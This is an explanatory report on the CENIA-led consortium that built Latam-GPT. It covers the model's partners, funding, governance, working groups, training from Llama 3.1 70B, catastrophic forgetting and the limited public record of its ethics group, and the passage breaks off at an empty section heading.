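# The CENIA-led consortium behind Latam-GPT: partners, work, funding and governance

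## CENIA, Latam-GPT and the course of the project from 2023 to 2026

Latam-GPT is a large language model made for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the work, and universities, libraries, foundations, public bodies and companies contributed. The figure most often quoted at the launch was more than 60 institutions. The first version cost about US$550,000. CENIA and Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, presented the model in Santiago on 10 February 2026, and developers have been able to download it since the end of May.

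The team built Latam-GPT by taking Llama 3.1 70B, a model trained and published by the US company Meta, and training it further on text from the region. This helps explain several contradictions in press accounts about the model's size and how "Latin American" it is.

### What CENIA is

CENIA is legally a private nonprofit corporation. Chile's civil registry, the Servicio de Registro Civil e Identificación, dates its legal existence from 8 February 2022 in the *Certificado de directorio de persona jurídica sin fines de lucro* (2026). Reuters, in *Latin American countries to launch own AI model in September* (2025), and Context, in *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, mistakenly called it "state-run". The mistake is understandable, since CENIA has "national" in its name, ministers announce its projects, and the state provides most of its funding. *What is Latam-GPT*,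 by De Santos Pascual for Euronews, describes it more accurately as "a private corporation with public funding".

ANID, Chile's state research agency, awarded CENIA's grant before the corporation was founded, under a programme that gives scientific centres of excellence several years of basic funding. ANID's *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021) records the grant as running from 2021 to 2025. Four universities founded the corporation: the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. They had asked for US$11.2 million and ANID granted US$10.1 million, according to CENIA's *Memoria año 2022 gestión de investigación, administrativa y asuntos económicos* (2023). The peso then fell, and at the 2022 exchange rate the grant was worth US$7.6 million.

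The Universidad Católica temporarily hosted CENIA at first. It employed the staff only on temporary contracts, and hiring and spending had to follow the university's procedures. After leaving this arrangement, CENIA could hire people and sign agreements in its own name, as a corporation with its own legal personality. In 2024, the centre signed more than 20 cooperation agreements (CENIA, *Memoria año 2024*, 2025), including one with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, which became Latam-GPT's main outside funder.

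CENIA also earned money of its own that same year. Its technology transfer unit, which builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, brought in US$644,000 from private clients and public tenders. CENIA put this at a little over 27% of its base income, which would make the base income about US$2.4 million. Outreach work such as courses and events earned about another US$300,000. The state grant was still by far the largest source of income.

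Each founding university has one of the board's seven seats. The other three go to a representative of Chilean industry, a representative of the principal investigators and the centre's director. (The registry certificate has eight names, from a list last updated in February 2022.) The director, Álvaro Soto, works on deep learning for vision and language. The certificate also lists him as president of the board, which oversees the centre. Rodrigo Durán ran outreach in 2022, when Rolando Martínez was manager, and later became manager himself, a job that involves coordinating the general running of the centre. According to his profile on the Inter-American Development Bank's blog, Durán studied business and public policy and had been chief of staff to Chile's undersecretary of science. He also directs the Latin American AI index that CENIA publishes with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission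 for the region. The index gave CENIA contacts in 19 countries. In the 2024 report, CENIA's staff wrote that they had learned from the index to involve established international bodies and local groups at the same time, and were doing the same for the language model.

### How the model works, and what the team added to it

A language model calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing a paragraph after a few hundred rounds.

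The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. The computer takes a passage from the training text, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Latam-GPT has about 70 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 140 gigabytes of memory. Running the model therefore requires several powerful graphics processors, so people who can download it freely may not be able to run it.

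Meta had already done most of the training, since Latam-GPT was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, its base model. The project's model card, which documents the model, describes two further stages of training. A copy of the card is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

The first stage was continued pretraining. This is the same next-token exercise, but the parameters start at Meta's values instead of random ones, so the model already has grammar and general knowledge when training on the regional text begins. That text, the LatamGPT Corpus 1.0, contains about 297 billion tokens, or roughly 230 billion words. As the parameters shift towards the new material, the model can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The language-model researcher Vladimir Araujo, in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, calls continued pretraining "deceptively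 hard" for this reason.

The second stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example instructions with good answers. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, and fine-tuning teaches it to answer. The name of the released file, Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, lists the base model (Llama 3.1), its size (70 billion parameters), the project, the fine-tuning method and the version.

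Latam-GPT is an open-weights model, so anyone can download its parameters and adapt them. Open weights do not imply that the training text is public or that use is unrestricted, and Latam-GPT remains subject to Meta's Llama licence.

An early project page described Latam-GPT as a model "built entirely in the region", from data collection and pretraining to the final refinement. Araujo says the phrase fits the work that the team did, but the weights "start life as Meta's model". I think most engineers would agree with this distinction.

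### From 50 to 70 billion parameters

In 2025, the reported size of Latam-GPT was 50 billion parameters. This figure appeared with an interview that Soto gave to WIRED en Español, which AI News reposted on 1 September in *Latam-GPT* (2025). By the launch, the reported size was 70 billion. *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026), published by bne IntelliNews, gives that figure and lists Llama 3.1 as the base model.

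The model's stated size most likely changed from 50 billion to 70 billion parameters because the team moved from an earlier design to Meta's 70B model. More training data would not explain the increase, since continued pretraining changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. Meta published Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion, so a 50-billion model could not have come from simply training one of them further. CENIA does not seem to have explained the change, so this explanation is an inference.

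Other numbers are simple errors. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model* (2026) lists "70000 parameters", probably because Spanish writes 70 billion as "70.000 millones" and "millones" was dropped. Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) gives 70 billion as the number of words in the training text instead of the number of parameters.

### The founders' reason for a regional model

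The founders' case for Latam-GPT starts with how little training data is in Spanish or Portuguese. The project's promoters say that Spanish makes up about 4% of the data used to train large models and Portuguese about 2%, figures that TeleSemana repeated in *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Latin America Reports gave the same figures, but neither outlet named a measurement behind them, so they are best treated as rough. The figures also count text by language, not by region, so the 4% includes text from Spain and the Latin American share must be smaller.

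The promoters' examples illustrate the problem better than the percentages do. Context reported that when CENIA's engineers asked ChatGPT for recent books and novels from Chile, they got little besides titles by Pablo Neruda, who died in 1973. At the launch, Boric contrasted the wealth of information about the siege of Calais with how little there is about the siege of Chillán, a battle of Chile's war of independence. These are anecdotes, and a critic could find similar gaps for any small country. But they show a lack of facts rather than of reasoning ability, so it makes sense to train a capable existing model on regional text, which also costs far less than building one from scratch.

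### Three years and three launch dates

The dates below come from news reports and from the project's own pages.

- January 2023: work begins, according to Fabian Cambero of Reuters.
- 2024: CENIA forms alliances in more than ten countries to collect and clean data, and trains trial versions on its own servers.
- 13 February 2025: CENIA announces the project and promises a launch in mid-2025, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *LatAmGPT* (2025). Valverde (2025), in *Chile Launches Latam GPT in 2025, Matching ChatGPT 3.5 Power*, gives the month as June, and Energy Magazine adds that there are to be three versions.
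- 17 June 2025: Chilean officials now speak of September.
- 10 September 2025: a column in La Nación, *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma* (2025), gives the launch date only as "2025".
- 25 November 2025: the team is still refining the model, according to Brookings, in *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.
- 10 February 2026: the launch ceremony takes place in Santiago.
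- 29 May 2026: the weights appear online, by the date that the hosting company Featherless gives in *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026). Omar Flórez, a member of the project, announces them on 1 June.
- October 2026: Microsoft signs a memorandum with CENIA that includes cloud credits.

The ceremony took place about eight months later than first promised, and the usable model came nearly a year late. CENIA does not appear to have publicly explained either postponement, or to have announced the move from September to early 2026. One plausible cause is the hardware. In February 2025 the plan relied on a new computing centre at the University of Tarapacá, in northern Chile. A year later the centre was still not running, and the team had trained the first version on cloud capacity rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Choosing a different base model would also have taken time.

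The label "two-year project" also looks odd, since the ceremony came three years and a month after January 2023. The phrase seems to be left over from earlier coverage. In 2025 Context wrote of a September launch "after two years of building", which was roughly true, though rounded down. TeleSemana was still writing of two years of development in October 2026, when nearly four had passed. The count may instead start in 2024, where CENIA's 2024 report places the regional alliances and the first trial versions. That would give two years to the launch. None of the sources gives a start date for its count.

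### The launch, and what people could use afterwards

The ceremony took place in Studio 4 of Televisión Nacional de Chile, the public broadcaster. TVR reported that it opened with a reading of "El grito", by the Chilean poet Gabriela Mistral, and closed with the national folk ballet. In between, Soto called the model a "technological public good", and speakers from CAF and from Data Observatory, a Chilean data centre that had backed the project, also took part. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) quotes Boric, whose term ended a month later, as saying, "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu." Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told AFP that on such a budget the model had "no chance" of competing with the major ones. Soto's stated aim was more modest than competing with them. He presented Latam-GPT as a foundation on which companies and public institutions could build applications,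 for example for hospitals with logistical problems.

On the day of the ceremony there was no public chatbot, although the trade magazine Intelligent CIO LATAM had earlier mentioned plans for one, and the model's weights could not be downloaded. AFP wrote that the model "will be available free of charge". Two days later, the consultancy Access Partnership still listed the licence terms and the availability of the weights among the open questions.

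Two reports contradict this, one placing the release earlier and the other later. *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (Convergencia Latina, 2026) reported in April that the project had released code, data and files in February. Latin America Reports wrote the day after the ceremony that the first version would come out in "September this year", which looks like a carryover of the abandoned 2025 date. The project's Hugging Face account, *LatamGPT*, holds the large model and a small tool for rating text. The large model was uploaded at the end of May, which resolves most of the disagreement. Some companies may have had earlier access, since the Chilean firm Digevo was already planning customer service programs for airlines and retailers at the time of the launch.

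Even the June release was incomplete. It included no benchmark scores, as Araujo noticed, so nobody could tell from it whether the extra training had helped. The model card listed a data catalogue and a technical report as coming "soon", and had the words "link coming soon" in place of a link to the training corpus.

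## Which institutions and countries took part

The model card released with the weights credits an alliance of more than 75 institutions with gathering the regional text. At the launch, less than four months earlier, most reports gave a figure of more than 60. But *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), published on the day of the ceremony by Chile's official promotion site, Marca Chile, still gave "more than 30", and the news agency AP reported 30 the next day. The country counts vary just as much, from eight to 20, and the reports that give a total often leave out the names.

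People inside the project supplied the most useful figures. *ILIA 2025*, CENIA's regional AI index, includes a case study of Latam-GPT with figures from Alexandra García, who runs data and partnerships for the project. Soto gave others in *Álvaro Soto, CENIA* (2025), an interview with RedCLARA, the organisation that connects Latin America's academic computer networks. Omar Flórez, who leads the pretraining, gave another count in his slides for a 2026 conference in Lima. Maia Levy Daniel, a technology policy specialist outside the project, was still using the launch figures in May in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (2026).

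| Date | Source | Institutions | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Buenos Aires Times, from a CENIA press release | more than 30 | 10, all named | more than 60 |
| September 2025 | AI News, from WIRED's interview with Soto | 33 partnerships | – | – |
| September 2025 | *ILIA 2025* | more than 40, including individuals | 12 | – |
| Late 2025 | RedCLARA | more than 50 | – | – |
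| Late 2025 | CENIA | more than 50 | – | more than 130 |
| 10 February 2026 | Marca Chile | more than 30 | – | 60 |
| 10 February 2026 | TVR, from Soto's speech | 65 formal alliances | 15 | more than 100 |
| 11 February 2026 | AP | 30 | 7 named besides Chile | – |
| 12 February 2026 | bne IntelliNews, from AFP | more than 60 | 8 | nearly 200 |
| 2026 | Flórez | more than 50 in Latin America | – | – |
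| May 2026 | Levy Daniel | 65 | 15 | – |
| Mid-2026 | Model card | more than 75 | 20 with text in the corpus | – |
| October 2026 | TeleSemana | about 60 | 15 | – |

### Why the number of institutions keeps changing

Growth explains most of the difference between the counts. In 2025 García said that CENIA had signed agreements with more than 40 institutions and individuals and was working on another 40, 16 of which were under contract review. Adding those 16 would bring the total to about 56, which fits the "more than 50" of late 2025. Adding all 40 would bring it to about 80, a little above the model card's figure. The 65 alliances at the launch fall between these totals. The sequence of 33, 40, 50, 65 and 75 is consistent with CENIA keeping a single list that grew, but does not prove that it did.

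The low figures at the launch are almost certainly old ones. Marca Chile's 30 institutions and 60 specialists match what CENIA announced in February 2025, as do its eight terabytes of text, "equivalent to millions of books", so its paragraph could have come from the old press release. The figure of 30 was reasonable in July 2025, when Semafor's *Chile leads push for 'Latam-GPT'* (2025) used it, but Brookings was still using it in late November, by which time CENIA had passed 50. TeleSemana's "about 60" from October 2026 also seems to repeat an outdated launch figure, since it comes with the same 15 countries and is lower than the number on the model card.

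One early figure does not fit. According to *ILIA 2025*, CENIA started the project in October 2023 and had 40 institutions "in less than a year". That would mean 40 partners by the autumn of 2024, several months before CENIA announced "more than 30". Perhaps the year began later, or perhaps the 40 included partners who had agreed but not yet signed. (Other accounts put the start in January 2023, which makes the problem worse.)

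The total also depends on what counts as one institution. García's total includes individuals. The Council of Rectors of Chilean Universities (CRUCH), one of the first partners, represents many universities but presumably counts as one entry. Soto told RedCLARA that the data came from "50 to 100 institutions". That range is far too wide for a list of signed contracts, so he was probably including every body whose text had reached the corpus in some way. Flórez's slides, which cite the project's website, list "strategic collaborating entities" separately from "partner institutions in Latin America", and his "more than 50" refers only to the partner institutions. Adding the funders, the cloud company and any partners in Spain or the United States would bring the total closer to 65.

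The best available figure for the launch is 65, which CENIA's director gave as an exact count of formal alliances. As of mid-2026, the project's latest figure is the model card's "more than 75" institutions, although the card does not define "institution".

### The people

The number of collaborators rose from more than 60 in February 2025 to more than 130 in late 2025, when CENIA had organised them into four working groups, and to nearly 200 at the launch. On launch day Soto said "more than 100", which is consistent with nearly 200 but unusually low for a rounded figure. He may have been counting only working group members, not occasional helpers.

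Soto says many of the contributors were volunteers. None of the counts is given in working hours or full-time posts, and some people may have contributed only a few afternoons, so "nearly 200 specialists" cannot be compared with the staff of a company that builds language models. Levy Daniel asks how sustainable the project is if people are donating their time, and notes that CENIA has not explained how it will keep them involved.

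Because the project had so many participants, people quoted about the model in the press may have worked on it. AP quoted Luis Chiruzzo, an engineering professor at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, calling it "a very important milestone for Latin America", but did not mention his involvement. bne IntelliNews used the same remark and reported that he had taken part in the project. Chiruzzo also warned that the model would struggle to compete with those of large companies.

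### Eight, 15 or 20 countries

bne IntelliNews wrote of specialists and institutions "across eight countries" without naming them. Valverde had published a list of exactly eight a year earlier: Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador, the United States, Spain, Peru and Uruguay. If these were the eight, it would be wrong to call them Latin American countries, because only six are. But the list leaves out Chile, which can hardly be missing from a count of everyone in a project that Chile leads. Valverde was evidently listing the countries where CENIA had help from abroad.

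The Buenos Aires Times, reporting the same announcement, listed those eight plus Chile and Costa Rica. Excluding Spain and the United States leaves eight Latin American countries: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. AP's report on the launch lists seven countries, and adding Chile gives the same eight except with Brazil in place of Costa Rica.

AP's version is more likely, since it dates from the same week as the count and Brazil had joined by then, but this is an inference. AP introduced its names with "including", so it did not present the list as complete, and Costa Rica's government had signed up two months before the launch. A full count of Latin American participants in February 2026 would therefore have reached at least nine. Eight is more likely to be the number of countries where the specialists worked than the number with a partner institution.

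That reading is also consistent with Soto's count of 15 countries on the same day. García had counted 12 in 2025, ten of them in Latin America, so it is believable that three more joined in the following months. Press reports name nine Latin American countries (the eight listed by AP, plus Costa Rica), Spain and the United States, which leaves at least four of the 15 unnamed. Latin America Reports wrote that Chile launched the model "together with 15 other countries", which would make 16, but the writer probably counted Chile twice.

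The 20 places on the model card are those that the training text covers: the 18 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, Brazil, and Puerto Rico, a US territory. Eleven appear on none of the lists of partners: Bolivia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Puerto Rico and Venezuela. Some of these may be among the unnamed countries in Soto's 15, but a country can be in the corpus without a partner institution because the team also used text from the web.

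The 20 countries do not include Haiti, Jamaica or any other part of the English-speaking Caribbean, so Chiruzzo overstated the coverage in telling AP that the model incorporates data from all the countries of the region. The project aims to cover "Latin America and the Caribbean", but its first corpus covers only part of that region.

### What each kind of partner gave

*ILIA 2025* names 11 of the more than 40 organisations contributing at the time, not counting CENIA. Intelligent CIO LATAM adds the National University of Córdoba, and a few partners have announced their own involvement. The table groups them by type.

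| Type | Named partners | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | Chile: CRUCH, University of Tarapacá; Mexico: INAOE, INFOTEC, CentroGEO; Argentina: National University of Córdoba; Colombia: the research group SIMG | Text, expertise and, at Tarapacá, a site for computers |
| Libraries, courts and parliaments | Rarely named; material from Peru and Argentina | Text |
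| Civil society | Uruguay: Datysoc; Argentina: Fundación Vía Libre | Contacts, legal advice and early help with data |
| Governments | Ministries in Chile and Costa Rica; agreements with Brazil and Colombia | Political backing and access to public bodies |
| Companies and technical foundations | United States: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft; Chile: Data Observatory | Cloud computing and technical help |
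| Development banks | CAF | Money |

The row for libraries, courts and parliaments has the least detail, even though these bodies hold much of the text that a model cannot get from the open web. Brookings mentions library records from Peru, court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia, but does not say who provided them. Flórez lists national libraries and congresses among the sources, also without naming them. In 2025 he also visited the science and technology commission of Peru's Congress to ask for data from its institutions. *ILIA 2025* reports the visit but not whether Congress agreed.

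Data Observatory's director, Rodrigo Roa, said that it had processed more than a billion documents and helped design the systems that clean and sort the text. The partners evidently range from technical teams working on the corpus to institutions that sent in files.

Sources also differ on which banks funded the project. Levy Daniel names the Inter-American Development Bank as a funder alongside CAF and Chile's science ministry, while the launch reports mention only CENIA and CAF. UNESCO joined to help distribute the model. Under an agreement described in AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO, CENIA partner to advance ethical AI in education across Latin America*, CENIA will make the model available to education ministries through a regional committee that UNESCO leads. The agreement could bring in users, but it adds no text or computing power.

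### Partners in Uruguay, Argentina and Colombia

CENIA's team found its first partners by going "door to door", as *ILIA 2025* puts it, starting with people it already knew. One was Datysoc, the Data and Society Laboratory in Uruguay, which has the best-documented role of any civil society partner. Its head, the lawyer Patricia Díaz, advises the project on copyright and the reuse of data for training. She said Datysoc's core role was to "facilitate contacts and provide guidance".

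Datysoc's contacts matter as much as its advice. The small Montevideo organisation works with the Latin American Alliance for Access to Knowledge, a network whose members want copyright law to make exceptions for education, libraries and research. Its members include Karisma in Colombia, Derechos Digitales in Chile and Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina. Through Datysoc, CENIA could reach people in several countries who already knew the law on copying texts and knew the institutions that hold them.

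Fundación Vía Libre, a digital rights organisation, was also among the first to join. CENIA began collecting data with this early group, so Vía Libre probably helped to find or supply Argentine text, and its copyright work would also have been useful. Its exact contribution is not public. Even less is known about the role of the National University of Córdoba. Intelligent CIO LATAM lists it beside Vía Libre as an Argentine participant but does not describe its work. The same passage says the text corpus has "50 trillion parameters", confusing the training text with the model, so it is not a reliable source for details. The university could have provided theses, journals, researchers or test questions, but there is no good evidence as to which.

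SIMG, a research group at the National University of Colombia, has published an account of working with CENIA. The two held their first official meeting in October 2024. SIMG presented its experience with QLoRA, a method of fine-tuning large models that stores a model's existing parameters in compressed form and leaves them unchanged while training a much smaller set of added ones. SIMG had used QLoRA in PhinGPT, a project on financial language, and says the method cut its training costs by about 65%, a saving relevant to a team with CENIA's budget.

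Most of the rest is planned work. SIMG intended to contribute a corpus of Colombian Spanish, test a version of Latam-GPT for finance, build a benchmark for regional varieties of Spanish and exchange students with CENIA. The first meeting is the only item that the group clearly describes as completed. Its sample code loads a Latam-GPT model with the note "when available", under a name that differs from the one CENIA eventually used. SIMG may have done more since then, but if CENIA counted it as a partner because of this relationship, the total includes at least one institution with no documented contribution beyond a meeting and plans for future work.

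### Brazil and the other governments

Governments usually joined after institutions from their countries had done so. CENIA had listed Costa Rica among the alliance's countries since February 2025, and in December the science ministries of Chile and Costa Rica signed a memorandum of understanding. According to El Ciudadano's *Latam-GPT Project*, the memorandum formalised Costa Rica's entry. BNamericas carried the press release, dated 19 December, under the headline *Chile, Costa Rica seal AI agreement to strengthen Latam-GPT project* (2025).

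Colombia followed the same order. Its institutions were on the February 2025 list, and SIMG had met CENIA even earlier, but the memorandum between the two countries appears only in February 2026, in Travel with Franco's *Colombia* (2026), a personal blog post whose details need some caution. The post describes Colombia's integration into Latam-GPT as part of a wider agreement on shared supercomputers, training programmes and researcher exchanges.

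In Brazil, the government seems to have become involved first. The country was on neither list in February 2025. In April, during a presidential tour, Chile and Brazil signed an agreement that made Brazil a "key partner", according to *Latin-accented AI* (2025), a newsletter from the financial firm Fynsa. The two countries planned to develop models together, exchange academics and share access to supercomputers.

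A regional model would be hard to make without Brazil, which has about a third of Latin America's people and nearly all of its Portuguese speakers. Brazil had much less need of Latam-GPT, since it had its own AI plan for 2024 to 2028. Fynsa put public investment in that plan at more than US$4 billion, over 7,000 times the cost of Latam-GPT's first version.

The results of the agreement are unclear. Brazil is one of the 20 countries in the corpus, Portuguese is one of the model's three supported languages, and AP listed Brazil among the countries whose institutions collaborated. But neither AP nor Fynsa names a Brazilian university, library or company, and the computing for the first version took place in Chile and on Amazon's servers in the United States. Brazil's documented part therefore consists of a government agreement and an unspecified amount of text. CENIA's promised data catalogue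 may show where that text came from.

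## How the work was divided among four groups

By late 2025, CENIA had divided more than 130 people into four groups: data, pretraining, ethics, and alignment and evaluation. *ILIA 2025* lists only three teams, one of which covers all stages of training. CENIA does not seem to have explained the difference. It most likely split the training team in two and gave the later stages to the people who test the model.

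| Group | Work | Named leader |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collects text, filters it, removes personal details and sorts it by country and subject | Alexandra García, project specialist at CENIA |
| Pretraining | Trains the base model further on the regional text | Omar Flórez, a Peruvian researcher |
| Ethics | Checks the data for bias, offensive content and duplicates, and protects the terms on which contributors gave their text | Gabriela Arriagada, university lecturer and CENIA researcher |
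| Alignment and evaluation | Teaches the model to answer well, and tests it | None named; Marcelo Mendoza, a CENIA researcher, leads the benchmarks |

Flórez is the only one of the four without a known post at CENIA. He spent more than a decade at US companies, including IBM Research, Intel Labs and Twitter, and in 2021 he sat on the technical committee that designed Peru's first national AI strategy. Whether CENIA pays him is not public.

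No public list shows who belongs to which group. In July 2026 the project's Hugging Face account, *LatamGPT*, showed 14 members but not their employers or groups. The project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, shows no members. Readers therefore cannot work out how many of the 130 were CENIA employees.

Data Observatory turned the design for the data systems into working software and helped Flórez's group spread the training across many processors. Datysoc led the legal work. CENIA's own staff handled the negotiations with partner institutions, which García ran, and the benchmarks, which Mendoza said were developed at CENIA.

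Institutions joined by signing agreements, often after CENIA had approached them. InfoQ, a software news site, reported in February 2025 that members of the public could send in Spanish texts that captured local usage. CENIA does not appear to have published a procedure for volunteers to join a working group.

The alignment and evaluation group's work is the least documented. Flórez planned a third stage of training after pretraining and fine-tuning, called direct preference optimisation. In this stage, developers give the model pairs of answers to the same question and adjust it to make the better one more likely. The model card describes only the first two stages, so version 1.0 does not seem to have gone through the third.

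### Researchers first, governments later

In a WIRED interview reposted by AI News, Soto said the project had worked for two years through "a very bottom-up process". People from different countries joined because they wanted to collaborate, and governments took an interest only later.

"Bottom-up" mostly fits how CENIA recruited people outside Chile, with Brazil as the main exception, but it fits less well inside Chile. The project always had official support. According to *ILIA 2025*, which CENIA co-publishes, Chile's science ministry and CAF took part "from the very beginning", and CENIA was already funded mainly by a state grant. Several of the earliest partners were also public bodies, such as the Mexican research centres INAOE, INFOTEC and CentroGEO.

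### Why the pretraining group started from Llama

Flórez's slides for the Lima conference compare two ways of getting a 70-billion-parameter model: training one from nothing, or continuing from Meta's. He used a standard estimate of the computing required:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter.

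Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations (6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion). Continuing from Llama on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.26 × 10²³, less than a sixth as many. Flórez calculated from these figures that training from scratch would take 39 days on 128 Nvidia H200 processors, and continuing from Llama would take six. Flórez estimated the costs at US$1.2 million and US$360,000, respectively.

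The ratio is sound, but the estimates in days are too low. Finishing in six days would require each processor to do about 1.9 quadrillion operations a second, almost double the H200's peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic normally used in training. Training runs usually reach less than half of that peak. At 40% of peak speed, the continued pretraining would take about four weeks on 128 processors or two weeks on 256, and training from scratch on 128 would take more than six months.

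A shortage of text was an even bigger obstacle than computing. García put the text from partner institutions at about 200 billion tokens in 2025, a tenth of the 2 trillion that the plan for training from scratch required, so most of the rest would have had to come from the web. Even 2 trillion is only about an eighth of the 15.6 trillion that Flórez gives for Llama. Training from scratch would have cost over three times as much and probably produced a model with far less knowledge of everything outside the region, so the group seems to have had little choice given its budget.

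Even the smaller job needed many processors working together. Besides the parameters, the machines must store a correction for each one and a running record of earlier corrections. For a model of this size, that usually comes to more than a terabyte, several times what a single processor can hold. The figure in the slides, 140 terabytes, looks like a mistake. The group divided the calculations in each layer of the model among the eight processors in one machine, while different machines worked on different batches of text. This keeps the heaviest traffic inside each machine, where processors exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with only 50 to 100 between machines.

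### The two phases and the loss of general knowledge

The group planned the training in two phases, with about 240 billion tokens of general text first, followed by 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material. Developers often save their best text for the end, when the adjustments to the model's parameters are getting smaller.

Flórez also proposed using perplexity to decide the order of the texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a passage, so a high score can mean that the text is difficult, unusual or garbled. Wayra, the rating tool on the project's Hugging Face account, estimates perplexity. It has 55 million parameters, which makes it small enough to score a very large collection with little compute.

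During this training the model got worse at things it could do before. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, fell from 73% to 63%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing.

This was catastrophic forgetting. Training a model to predict court rulings or regional histories changes parameters that also store what it learned about chemistry or algebra, and nothing in the new text corrects them if those abilities decline.

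The group tried two remedies for this problem, which Flórez titled "Forget vs. adaptation." One was to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Flórez compared rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The highest was close to the 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ that Meta had used to train Llama, when the model still had almost everything to learn. At 10⁻⁶ the adjustments are a hundred times smaller than at 10⁻⁴, which protects what the model already knows but limits how much it can learn.

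The group's other remedy was replay, which meant mixing science and mathematics text back into the training so that the model kept training on those subjects too. In the comparison, replay is marked only for the two lower learning rates. If the run at 10⁻⁴ did not use replay, the effects of replay and a lower rate cannot be separated. The slides also include a training schedule with rates as low as 10⁻⁷, so it is unclear which settings produced the released model.

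Other regional projects deal with the same problem. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the continued pretraining of two Nvidia models for Southeast Asian languages. To preserve the original models' abilities, the project relied less on general web text and more on mathematics, science, code and worked reasoning. Poro 2, described in AMD's *Continued Pretraining*, is an even closer comparison because it adapts the same Llama 3.1 70B to Finnish. AMD reports that Poro 2 became substantially better at Finnish and kept solid English, so a large loss is not inevitable with this base model. However, Llama was already good at Spanish and Portuguese, so Latam-GPT had less to gain than Poro 2 and just as much to lose.

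It is uncertain how well the remedies worked. Araujo tested the released model independently in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, although he had written a paper with Soto and Mendoza in 2021. On a Spanish test related to MMLU, the model scored about 16 points below Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning normally raises such scores a little, and it had raised the MMLU score of Meta's version by about four points. Araujo therefore suspected that the continued pretraining had caused the low score, but he called this a hypothesis because CENIA has not released the model from before fine-tuning.

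Flórez's figures make the suspicion much stronger, since they show that general knowledge fell during continued pretraining in at least one run. They do not account for all 16 points. Part of the gap may come from fine-tuning, on which Meta did far more work than a project of this size could. A score for the model before fine-tuning would separate the two causes. The group presumably has one, and the promised technical report would be the natural place to publish it.

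### What the ethics group has produced

CENIA was working on AI ethics before Latam-GPT existed. Arriagada, a philosopher by training, is an assistant professor of AI and data ethics at the Universidad Católica, according to the Institute of Applied Ethics' *Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau*. Her CV, from the Instituto de Éticas Aplicadas UC (2024), shows that she began working with CENIA's ethics committee in December 2022.

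The best account of that earlier work is *¿Cómo navegar el camino hacia la ética en IA?* (2023), by López Moncada, Davidoff and Arriagada Bruneau. It describes an Ethics Working Group that CENIA's scientific committee had asked for. The group had one representative from each of the centre's five research lines, with advice from a sociologist and two lawyers, who volunteered. Interviews and focus groups with CENIA's staff showed little formal knowledge of AI ethics and a tendency to see ethics as something negative.

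They responded with a guide for research projects. The group reviewed seven earlier surveys of AI principles and chose three general principles for CENIA: sustainability, human rights and human control of AI. It treated others, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, as part of researchers' professional responsibility. Project teams would answer questions about risks and how to reduce them. The questions would depend on factors such as whether the team used personal data or expected to put a system into use. CENIA began piloting the guide in the second half of 2023.

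López Moncada and colleagues wanted researchers to treat ethics as a way to improve their work instead of a limit on it. They distinguished this from the role of a research ethics committee, which protects study participants. The distinction is a good one because AI systems often do harm only after the research is over. But a guide depends on people choosing to follow it, and the article does not mention any power to reject a project.

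CENIA set up the ethics group for Latam-GPT in June 2025 to ensure the project kept to its ethical standards. By then the data team had been collecting text for well over a year. The ethics group's members are not public, and neither are any reports, lists of rejected texts or accounts of disagreements. The project's GitHub page includes a filter for removing personal information and software for training classifiers to detect toxic text. The ethics work called for tools like these, but it is unclear who wrote them or how well they performed on the corpus.

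CENIA's aims for the group were also too high. *ILIA 2025* says the ethics team verifies that the data are "free from biases", which nobody can do for hundreds of billions of tokens. The model card more realistically warns that the model may reproduce biases in its training data. It also leaves filters, monitoring and limits on use to whoever builds a product with the model. That is common for open-weights models, but it means the ethics group influenced version 1.0 mainly through the data.

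There is no published case of the group refusing a source, delaying the release or changing the training. It may have done so privately, and checking the terms on which partners gave their text would have given it opportunities. The public evidence suggests that the group was advisory, and it is not known what formal powers it had, if any.

### Unpaid work, credit and training

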